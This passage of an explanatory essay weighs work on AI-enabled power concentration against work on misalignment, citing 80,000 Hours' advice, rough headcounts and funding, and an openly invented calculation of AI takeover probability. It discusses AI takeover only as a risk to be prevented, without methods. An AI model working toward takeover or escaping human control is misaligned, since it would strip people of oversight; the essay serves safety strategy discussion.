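She prefers measures that would help in many scenarios. They include AI tools that let the public check facts and make forecasts, and access to frontier AI for legislators, courts and investigative journalists as well as the executive. These measures would make it easier to notice an attempt to seize power, whoever was behind it. Most would probably leave *m* about the same or lower it slightly, so people with very different estimates of takeover risk could support them.

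### Whether a wider agenda would dilute effort

Finally, people working on misalignment complain that they have a hard problem and perhaps only a few years to solve it, so they can't also take responsibility for the future of democracy.

80,000 Hours thinks that, for now, most people should bear power concentration in mind without working on it directly, partly because the subject is new and a badly executed plan could backfire. A misalignment researcher who followed this advice would keep the same job and only occasionally ask who would gain power from a proposal. For people who are well placed to work on power concentration, 80,000 Hours thinks doing so is probably the best option.

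So far, few people work on AI-enabled power concentration, and it has little funding. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people, not all of them full-time, while the EuroSafeAI researcher estimates that perhaps a dozen work on it full-time. As of September 2025, the only public grant programme that 80,000 Hours knew of was worth $4 million. Both headcounts are rough, but even a large percentage increase would add only a small number of people.

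Suppose that considering both risks leads a government to choose the checked single project over the unchecked one, but takes researchers away from alignment. Under the invented figures, losing those researchers would outweigh the benefit only if it raised the checked project's chance of AI takeover from 8 per cent to more than 11.4 per cent. Spending a few extra weeks reviewing a proposal seems unlikely to have such a large effect, but moving half the field to other work might.

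The complaint is more persuasive about politics than about research. Legislators have limited time, and a campaign that warned about both rogue AI and dictators could leave them unsure what to do. 80,000 Hours also worries that the subject could provoke opposition, and suggests the less adversarial phrase "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Davidson, however, thinks that if there is no strong evidence of misalignment, the danger of coups might persuade people to support slowing AI down when the danger of AI takeover has not.

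However, these new supporters might want a different kind of slowdown. Someone who fears a coup has good reason to reject a powerful agency that answers only to the president, while someone who fears misalignment might accept it as the quickest way to act. An alliance between them could agree on the aim and then split over the first draft of the law. This is another reason for the two groups to talk before either has settled on a plan.

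Most safety work doesn't need this kind of review. Researchers and officials could save it for proposals that change who may build, run or stop the strongest systems, such as a licensing law or a plan to develop those systems in a single project.
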